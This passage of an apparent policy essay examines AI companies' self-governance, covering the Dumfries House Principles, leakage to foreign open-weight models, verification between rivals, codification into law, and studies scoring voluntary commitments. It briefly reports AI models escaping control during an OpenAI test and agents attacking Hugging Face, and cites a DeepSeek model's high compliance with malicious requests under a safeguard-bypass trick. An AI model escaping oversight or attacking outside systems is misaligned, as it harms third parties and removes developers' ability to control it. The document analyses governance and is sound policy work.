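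The signatories agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help, which commits them to very little. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the declaration's content, but he told Global News that it would never work without regulators and people "to do the follow-ups" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). He seems partly right, since the counter-terrorism forum became more useful after it had staff and a procedure, although no regulator ran it.

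### What the Dumfries House Principles add

The Dumfries House Principles are broader than the Paris Call and ask less of companies. In Infobae's summary, the ten principles are:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the technological frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and must not go unchecked.
5. Humans must remain accountable when the stakes are highest.
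6. The principles apply in the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI must be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should create more opportunities for decent work.
10. It can and should extend the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

The detailed wording is a little firmer. Humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, and a ceremonial sign-off isn't enough, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* reported that the drafters also called for rigorous testing before deployment. But companies don't have to report whether they do any of this.

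Under the principles, red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself without permission, and attacks on critical systems require international agreement. This is in effect an admission that companies can't settle the most dangerous questions by themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who welcomed the principles, drew the same conclusion and urged governments to listen to the companies' own warnings.

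The organisers' main asset is their ability to bring people together. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI argued in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) that Britain has a voice partly because it isn't one of the two countries leading the field. News reports of the launch name no Chinese developer among the guests, but the Ditchley Foundation held a discussion with Chinese participants before the Bletchley summit, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). It could hold another before November 2027, when the British prime minister hopes G20 leaders, including those of the United States and China, will ratify an agreement on AI.

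### Leakage

Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to companies or countries outside the rules. Suppose the safeguards used by a regime's members turn away 100 would-be attackers. If 60 of them get the same help from a foreign open-weight model, the leakage is 60%. The safeguards still stop the other 40, who may lack the skill or hardware to run a model themselves.

The main gap in AI companies' self-governance is open-weight models from China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the leading American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The Chinese models' safeguards have also been weaker. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for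 American models. The centre also has the job of promoting American AI, which gives it an interest in the result, but anyone can download the DeepSeek model and repeat the test.

Some critics conclude that a Western regime is pointless because a determined user will soon be able to download whatever its members refuse to provide, with any safeguards stripped out. They add that the members lose customers and perhaps their lead, so the countries with the strictest rules end up with less influence over the technology.

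This argument is strong against a promise to withhold an ability forever but much weaker against a delay, because a few months can be enough to prepare. Suppose attackers could use a new ability to do damage until defences are ready, which takes 12 months. If every developer releases it immediately, the public is exposed for 12 months. If the leading developers hold it back and an open model catches up after six months, the exposure falls to six months. If defences take two years, the same delay cuts exposure only from 24 months to 18. If they take less than six months, the delay prevents the exposure entirely.

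Security flaws are a good case for restraint because a software maker can often fix one within weeks of learning about it. Protection against a new biological weapon could take years. Both estimates apply only if the defenders know what is coming and start immediately.

The size of the members' lead also limits how long they can slow down. In the next table, outsiders start six months behind. The second column shows the case where they keep advancing at full speed, and the third shows the case where they slow to 80% of that speed because they partly depend on copying the leaders.

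| Members' speed | Time until outsiders catch up: full speed | Time until outsiders catch up: 80% speed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of normal | 24 months | 120 months |
| 50% of normal | 12 months | 20 months |
| Complete stop | 6 months | 7.5 months |

If outsiders kept their full speed, the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, and a year-long stop would use up more than all of it. A moderate slowdown can last much longer before the lead is gone, particularly if outsiders depend on the leaders.

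AI companies outside a self-governance regime seem to depend to some extent on its members. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude and train their own models on them. If the accusation is right, a joint effort to stop such copying would slow the outsiders and make it easier for members to exercise restraint. It would also antagonize companies that a wider regime needs, including MiniMax, which joined the Seoul commitments after the summit.

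Leakage matters less for dangers that arise inside the leading companies. An unreleased model that escapes its developer's control is just as dangerous whether or not a weaker one is available for download. Rules on monitoring and internal use can therefore reduce a serious risk even if no Chinese company follows them, as long as they don't slow the companies that follow them so much that a careless outsider takes the lead.

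Chinese developers may also narrow the gap in the rules for their own reasons. Alibaba has released many open-weight models, but it kept the weights of its large Qwen3-Max model private in 2025. A company that wants to charge for its best model has a commercial reason to do the same. Hugging Face could help by refusing to host powerful models that nobody has tested, although developers could still publish them on Alibaba's library, ModelScope.

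### What rival countries' companies could check

Chinese and American developers would have little reason to trust each other's promises, so a common rule would have to depend on facts each side can confirm.

| What to check | How a foreign rival could check it | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policies | Read them | Whether the company follows them |
| Safeguards in a released model | Test the model | Earlier versions and the training process |
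| Growth in computing power | Study satellite images, electricity supplies and chip purchases | What the chips are doing |
| Training runs and internal use | Send inspectors or examine records from the chips | Depends on how much access both sides allow |

Released models are the easiest place to start. Open-weight models are easier to check than closed ones because testers need no permission and can examine the weights. Western researchers can therefore learn more from testing a Chinese open-weight model than Chinese researchers can from testing GPT-6.2 Astra, which is closed.

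Cooperation gets harder when companies have to share confidential information. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, the US government put it on the Entity List. American companies generally need a licence to supply listed companies with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. Showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer can count as an export even within the United States. Published information is largely exempt, and the rules make some allowance for work on technical standards. So an American developer could publish a test, but it would need legal advice before privately explaining to Zhipu how its safeguards work.

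Chinese law creates a similar problem in the other direction. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to report security flaws to the government within two days, and the rules restrict sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations. It isn't clear how far the rules cover weaknesses in AI models, but an American developer that warned a Chinese competitor about one would have to assume that Chinese officials might soon hear of it. Chinese companies could reasonably fear the same of American intelligence agencies.

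The companies could get around some of this with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a document, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single character. A developer could publish the hash of its test plan before it trains a model, without revealing the plan. Later, an evaluator from a country that both sides accept, perhaps Singapore, could read the plan and confirm that the developer hadn't rewritten it to suit the results. The hash wouldn't show whether the test was any good.

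Checking a secret training run would take special hardware. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. An inspector could later choose some of these fingerprints, repeat short stretches of the training and see whether the results match. The developer would have to reveal its data and code to the inspector, so they would need a facility that neither could spy on.

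The Chinese side would also have to trust the chips. In July 2025, China summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a way to track them or shut them down remotely, which the company denied. A monitoring feature that the US government demanded would raise the same suspicion. Soviet and Western reactor operators exchanged accident reports during the Cold War, but neither side asked the other to install monitoring equipment or expected the other to gain a decisive lead from its power stations.

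## Dealing with governments

A company can turn away a foreign inspector but has to obey its own government. When a private regime is already operating, a government can copy the regime's rules into law (codification), give the regime public powers (delegation), replace it with an agency (replacement), or decide that no law is necessary (forestalling).

| Relation | Example | What companies gain or lose | What citizens gain or lose |
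|---|---|---|---|
| Codification | California's law on frontier AI | Rivals must bear the same costs, but nobody can drop the rule | They get penalties for breaches, but may be stuck with a weak rule that companies wrote |
| Delegation | FINRA, which oversees American brokers | The regulator knows the business, but companies can't leave | The industry pays for inspections, but voters have little say over the inspectors |
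| Replacement | Oversight of American auditors since 2002 | Customers trust them more, but they lose control of the rules | They get independent enforcement, but may lose speed and expertise |
| Forestalling | American video game ratings, which the industry set up in 1994 under threat of a law | They keep the freedom to revise the rules, but must keep the public satisfied | They get some protection sooner, but can't enforce it |

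American audit firms used to police themselves by reviewing one another, but they lost control of this regime after a scandal. In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt, and its false accounts discredited its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Within weeks, the rival firm Deloitte & Touche finished its review of Andersen and gave it a passing grade. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose inspectors now examine audit firms.

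A government crowds out private rules most plainly by replacing them, but it can also do so by accident. US officials did this when their weak draft guidance on DNA screening made talks on stricter private standards less urgent. Private rules crowd out public ones when they make voters and legislators lose interest in a law.

### Doing just enough to prevent a law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett model how strict a private rule has to be to prevent a law. In their model, companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. Citizens then decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby over how strict the law will be. Companies that look ahead will restrain themselves just enough that citizens don't find a campaign worthwhile.

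Suppose each unit of strictness is worth 10 to citizens and costs companies 5. A campaign would cost citizens 30 and win a law with a strictness of 8, for a net gain of 80 − 30 = 50. If companies voluntarily adopt a strictness of 5, citizens get the same 50 without campaigning, and companies pay 25 instead of 40. If a campaign cost only 10, companies would have to offer a strictness of 7, and if it cost 80 or more, companies would offer nothing.

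Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett conclude that, under certain conditions, forestalling a law with a weaker private rule leaves both sides at least as well off. In the example, citizens lose nothing and companies save 15. But the benefit comes entirely from avoiding the campaign. If campaigning cost nothing, the law would produce a net benefit of 80 − 40 = 40, compared with 25 under the private rule. Making it cheaper for citizens to organise therefore helps them even if they never campaign, because companies have to offer more.

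The economists also found some evidence for their theory in American pollution data. Toxic emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which presumably made the threat of a campaign more credible.

The welfare result is less reassuring for AI. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep using it, but a developer can quickly rewrite a safety policy. Citizens who expected companies to drop their promise halfway through would value it at only 25 and campaign for the law. The danger is that citizens wrongly expect the promise to last, or can't see that compliance is only symbolic. The calculation also leaves out people who can't campaign, such as foreigners and future generations, whom an AI catastrophe could harm just as badly.

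In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz used survey experiments on voters, activists and government officials to test whether voluntary action by companies weakens demand for laws. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

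These were answers to survey questions about the environment, so they don't show how long the effect would last or how large it would be for AI. They do suggest that holdouts weaken a voluntary scheme politically as well as practically. Many Americans were dissatisfied even before the White House accord. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from earlier in the year in which 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll five weeks after the accord, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Some of them were probably thinking of electricity bills, but AI evidently remained a political issue after the accord.

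### Wall Street's private regulator

People who want to delegate AI oversight often cite FINRA as a model. American securities regulation grew out of rules that stock exchanges made for their own members. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers outside the exchanges to form associations that could discipline their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

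FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers, and the firms' fees and fines pay for its work. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its penalties. Taxpayers therefore get a large inspection force and pay only to supervise it. Brokers get inspectors who understand their trade, and none can undercut the others by leaving FINRA.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, showed how badly such a body can fail. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The association was supposed to police these dealers, but they had great influence over it. In 1996 the SEC censured the association, which promised to spend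 $100 million on better oversight and gave people from outside the industry more power. Outside researchers had found the problem in public price data, and a government agency had the authority to fix it.

FINRA also lets many offenders keep working in the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost them found new jobs in the industry within a year. This study was possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, and nobody publishes comparable records about AI developers.

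FINRA's best-known failure, missing Bernard Madoff's multibillion-dollar fraud, is harder to blame on self-regulation. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Madoff's brokerage for years, but he ran the fraud through an advisory business that FINRA had no authority to inspect. The SEC had that authority and ignored detailed warnings.

Other critics think FINRA has too much power for a private body. In November 2024, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that could shut a developer out of the market would face the same objection, so Congress would have to provide for a quick government review.

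David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, opposes a "FINRA for AI", which he says Amodei and Hassabis support. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he calls its self-regulation "a total fig leaf", because the body would report to the government and approve models before release. He predicts that models would wait in a queue while China pulled ahead.

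Sacks is right about the label, since FINRA is an example of co-regulation. But FINRA vets and inspects firms without approving each trade. An AI body could similarly license developers and check their procedures without making every model queue for approval, and hold back a model only if it crossed a danger threshold.

### Private regulators with a public licence

FINRA has no competitors, so a broker who finds it slow or lax can't choose another regulator. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes a market of private regulators instead. The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and would license and oversee the regulators responsible for achieving it. Every AI company would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete on cost and on better ways of checking. Clark and Hadfield distinguish this from self-regulation because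 elected governments, not the companies, would decide what the rules must achieve.

Clark and Hadfield also discuss cases where similar arrangements went wrong. Credit rating agencies, which earned their fees from the sellers of the securities they rated, gave high grades to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The US aviation regulator relied on Boeing's own staff for much of the certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed. They draw more hopeful lessons from the private bodies that certify medical devices and from approved regulators of lawyers in Britain.

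Their scheme depends on the government being able to tell good regulators from bad ones. That is feasible for the commercial drones in their worked example, which would have enough accidents to compare, but much harder for catastrophes. Suppose a lax regulator lets each of five developers run a 2% chance of catastrophe every year, while a strict one holds each of five others to 0.2%. After ten years, the lax regulator still has a 36% chance of having had no catastrophe, and the strict one has a 90% chance. The government would have to compare them on near misses and staged tests instead.

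Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, borrows the idea of competing private regulators but makes joining voluntary:

- A government commission licenses private bodies that have the technical skill and are independent of the industry.
- A developer that opts in must meet its chosen body's standards and undergo a yearly audit.
- In return, people harmed by someone who misused the developer's model can't sue the developer for damages.
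- The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.
- If a private body is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses protection.

The last rule is meant to stop companies from choosing the most lenient regulator, since one careless client could make all its other clients lose their protection. But if one regulator had certified four of the five leading developers, the commission might hesitate to punish three careful companies for the fourth one's accident.

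Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse because AI is a basic technology like electricity, and nobody sues the power company when a criminal uses electricity. Judges and juries without technical training would write the first standards, case by case. He adds that only about half the money paid out in such lawsuits reaches the victims.

Even half the money is more than some victims might get under Ball's plan, because someone who lost their savings to a fraudster using a chatbot could usually sue only the fraudster, who may be impossible to find. Legislators could add a compensation fund like the federal one for vaccine injuries, which Ball says delivers about 85% of the money to victims. He would also accept weaker protection, such as a version that stops at $500 million of damage. His plan leaves developers liable for their own models' conduct, so it wouldn't have protected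 OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Ball's scheme attracts companies only if they fear lawsuits. Suppose certification costs 8 a year. A developer that expects misuse claims to cost it 20 a year will join, but one that expects to pay only 3, because courts rarely hold developers responsible, will stay out. Legislators who want the scheme to work therefore have to keep liability strong for companies that don't join.

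Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have since proposed licensed private checkers in Congress. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would let a new Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

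### How company practice is becoming law

| Law | What it takes from company practice | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice (2025) | Safety frameworks, tests for dangerous abilities and reports on each model | A regulator that can demand evidence and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Published safety frameworks and reports on new models | A duty to follow the framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers, and fines of up to $1 million per violation |
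| New York's RAISE Act (in force January 2027) | Published safety frameworks | Incident reports within 72 hours, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois' SB 315 (in force January 2027) | Published frameworks, and outside reviews like those Anthropic commissions | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The European Union wrote the general duties into law and left the details to a voluntary code. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The code, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies and campaign groups, explains how to do this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to prove that it does.

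Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) show in *Regulating AI Agents* that protection against deliberate misuse of AI agents depends heavily on the code. The code requires extensive safeguards against such misuse, while the Act itself gives it relatively little attention. But they worry that developers' wide discretion and the industry's role in setting standards could weaken those requirements.

California went further in letting companies write their own rules. A large developer chooses what its safety framework says, and the state can fine it for departing from that framework. This makes the company's commitments enforceable, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to remove anything precise. A developer can still loosen its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons. The law therefore didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, which it did in February 2026, eight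 weeks after the law took effect.

Illinois relies less on companies' voluntary promises. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster called the Illinois law the first by any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it in July, two months before six companies promised outside audits in the White House accord. Any signatory covered by the law was therefore partly promising what it will soon have to do anyway.

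Congress may copy these laws and then override them. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would require safety frameworks and two outside audits a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). For three years, it would also block state laws on how companies develop models. They later split the draft into separate bills. Trahan's office says the package would bring the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Companies would then have one set of rules, but a state that wanted stricter ones would have to wait.

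California is already considering stricter rules. Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations would let the state order a model's shutdown in an emergency and place every major developer under continuous independent evaluation. They would also let the state limit how much computing power a company gives to AI that does AI research. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California can act before Congress because its governor and legislature largely agree, and because developers couldn't move their researchers elsewhere within months. He thinks a court challenge threatens the plan more than Congress does. The legislature was due to return on December 7.

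### Who should go first

People who accept that some AI law is necessary still disagree about whether companies should develop the rules before legislators do. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue for private standards, stressing their speed and reach across borders. They urge policymakers to compare these standards with laws as they are in practice, not with an ideal law. They accept that standards are not binding, lack democratic approval and can come under the industry's control, but think good procedures can limit these problems.

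Their argument is strongest where nobody yet knows what the rule should be. Ball notes that many legal thresholds set before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem before they answer, would not have covered those models. Their argument is weaker for a duty to report incidents or admit an inspector, because legislators can write such a duty without settling those questions.

The White House prefers to let companies act first. On September 29, 2026, the day of the accord, Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", the Associated Press reported. In June, however, his administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that drug companies can't approve their own drugs and Boeing can't certify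 its own planes as ready to fly.

Also on September 29, Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that, according to Warner's office, Republican Ted Cruz objected. The accord may have given opponents of a law another argument, but it didn't create the deadlock. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning, before anyone had signed the accord, that wider talks on a safety bill were stuck.

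Amodei signed the accord and then asked for a law. He had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30 Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

1. **Risk assessment:** Developers would assess the dangers of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
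3. **Embedded evaluators:** Officials or licensed private experts would work inside each company, much as bank supervisors do.
4. **Speed limits on self-improvement:** A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.
5. **Pacing:** The government could stop a company from training or using a more capable model until its safeguards had caught up.

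Amodei wants a law because a single company that breaks its voluntary promises can endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, whereas Obernolte and Trahan would override state rules. He would also keep companies liable for damages even when they comply with the rules, which is close to the opposite of Ball's bargain. Meanwhile, Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the one he wants in law, which shows the limit of what he thinks one company can do alone.

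Critics in industry and Congress attacked the plan. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, pointed out in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that nobody can block models above a threshold without a reliable way to measure it, and that Amodei admits the measures are still in development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that humans can't control, replied on social media that laws are better than blog posts.

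The most common charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules it wants from the officials who are supposed to control it. Doescher (2026) argues from the right, in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly. Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes a similar point about the accord, which allows for its steps to become law later. The signatories already take many of those steps, so smaller competitors would bear most of the new cost.

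Fixed costs do favour large companies. An audit programme that costs $20 million a year would take 4% of revenue at a developer that earns $500 million a year, but 0.04% at one that earns $50 billion. The state laws reduce this problem by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

The evidence on whether Amodei's plan is self-serving is mixed. A waiting period would hurt the leading companies most, including his own, and companies that want to capture a regulator don't usually ask to remain liable for damages. But he also wants tighter export controls and stronger measures against copying models, which would hold back Anthropic's cheaper Chinese rivals. Legislators can judge the plan without settling his motives by asking whether each rule would still make sense if a company with no stake in the market had proposed it, and by letting small developers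 and independent researchers comment on the draft.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a federal law needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Democrats will have at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. They would need 290 and 67 votes to override a veto if every member voted, so dozens of Republicans would have to join them.

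Britain is trying a different order, seeking international principles before a national law. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a text his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Burnham indicated that an international agreement should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

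This order is defensible because the leading developers are American and Chinese, and a strict British law might only delay their releases in Britain. But Britain doesn't need other countries' agreement to strengthen its AI Security Institute, which still tests unreleased models only when developers allow it. A short law could require developers to allow this testing as a condition of selling frontier models in Britain, and other governments could copy the requirement into the compact.

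## Measuring whether the regime works

Legislators who copy private rules into law, and customers who insist on them, need to know which rules made anyone safer. Companies usually point to the number of signatories or to their published policies, which are easy to count but don't show what a company does.

### Four outcomes

Each outcome in this table is harder to prove than the one above it.

| Outcome | Evidence needed | Why it may mislead |
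|---|---|---|
| Companies signed | A dated list of signatories | They may have promised only what they already did |
| Companies published something | The documents, including earlier versions | A company can publish a policy and ignore it |
| Companies changed their conduct | Inspections, internal records or repeatable tests, from before and after | They might have changed anyway |
| Harm fell | Counts of losses or near misses, and of the activity that led to them | Disasters are rare, and other causes change at the same time |

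Researchers couldn't credit Responsible Care with any fall in pollution, though it would have looked like a success if judged only by its number of members and codes.

### What to compare members with

Suppose a regime's members stop 60% of staged escapes in the year before they join and 80% in the year after. Some of that gain would have come anyway, because monitoring tools keep improving. If similar companies outside the regime went from 50% to 65%, the members would probably have gained about 15 percentage points without it, so the regime probably added about 5. This estimate assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace without the regime.

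Comparisons between members and outsiders are often misleading because companies choose whether to join, a problem that also complicated the studies of Responsible Care. A developer with a large safety team can sign a safety promise with little extra effort, so the regime may appear to have caused precautions that its members already took. Outsiders may also copy the members' methods, which narrows the gap between the two groups even though the regime improved both.

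With so few frontier developers, even a clear result could be luck. If three out of six companies join, there is a one-in-twenty chance that they will be the three that improve most even if joining makes no difference, because there are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six. If all six join, there are no non-members to compare them with, as happened with American nuclear operators.

Counting disasters helps even less, because developers can avoid them for years even when the risk is unacceptably high. If six developers each had about a 9.5% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them caused one in five years.

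Companies could get better evidence by experimenting on their own work. A developer has few competitors to compare itself with, but it does an enormous number of test runs. It could add a new safeguard to a random half of them, keep only the existing protections on the rest, and see within weeks whether the safeguard prevents small failures. The experiment wouldn't show whether the safeguard would stop a catastrophe, or whether the company would have adopted it without the regime.

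### How companies scored on the White House promises

The most systematic scoring so far covers the voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, using only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of that year. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

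The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% in that area, and 11 of them scored zero.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other companies. This gap may not mean that the Forum improves its members' conduct, because members included some of the largest developers, which had the most to publish, and one question gave credit largely for belonging to the Forum. The study also has no scores from before the commitments, so it can't show that signing changed anything.

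A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because the researchers counted only public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures private. Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they didn't generate either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

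### What happened to the Seoul promises

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original sixteen Seoul signatories just after their February 2025 deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

More signatories published safety frameworks later, but not all did. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a paper from November 2025, found that eight of the 20 eventual signatories had no safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices.

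The frameworks that did appear left a lot out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which developed their standards over decades. The median was 18%, and the scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The low scores weren't only due to the AI industry's inexperience, because a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

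Companies also keep changing their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall.

Readers who relied on the companies' own summaries would have missed many of these changes. When companies described a revision, they omitted 30% of the significant changes and mentioned another 34% only in general terms. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that accelerates research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In February 2026, Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause, but didn't mention that it had also dropped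 a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Zhu used Claude models for much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. The exact percentages depend on where a coder draws the line between a vague announcement and a clear one. The individual examples are easier to trust because anyone can compare the two versions.

### The AI Safety Index

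The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, with a maximum score of 4.3. They used public documents, test results and the companies' survey answers, and each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI.

| Company | Signed at Seoul? | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
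|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The seven Seoul signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67, but the top four companies account for the whole difference. The other three signatories, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral, average 0.62. The difference is therefore weak evidence that signing helps. More probably, the leading American developers had both the staff to write safety policies and a reason to sign.

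Of the eight companies that had an earlier grade, four received a lower one and one received a higher one. The panel may have become stricter, but Future of Life Institute reviewers also complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. The promises of 2023 and 2024 therefore look like a poor guide to what companies will do now.

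OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead both this index and the White House study. Both assessments rely heavily on company disclosures, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The index gave OpenAI its highest marks for assessing risk, partly because the company ran a wide range of tests. In July 2026, after the index's evidence cutoff of June 3, OpenAI's models escaped during one of those tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a model used only inside the company was mainly responsible, so testing its products could not have revealed the problem.

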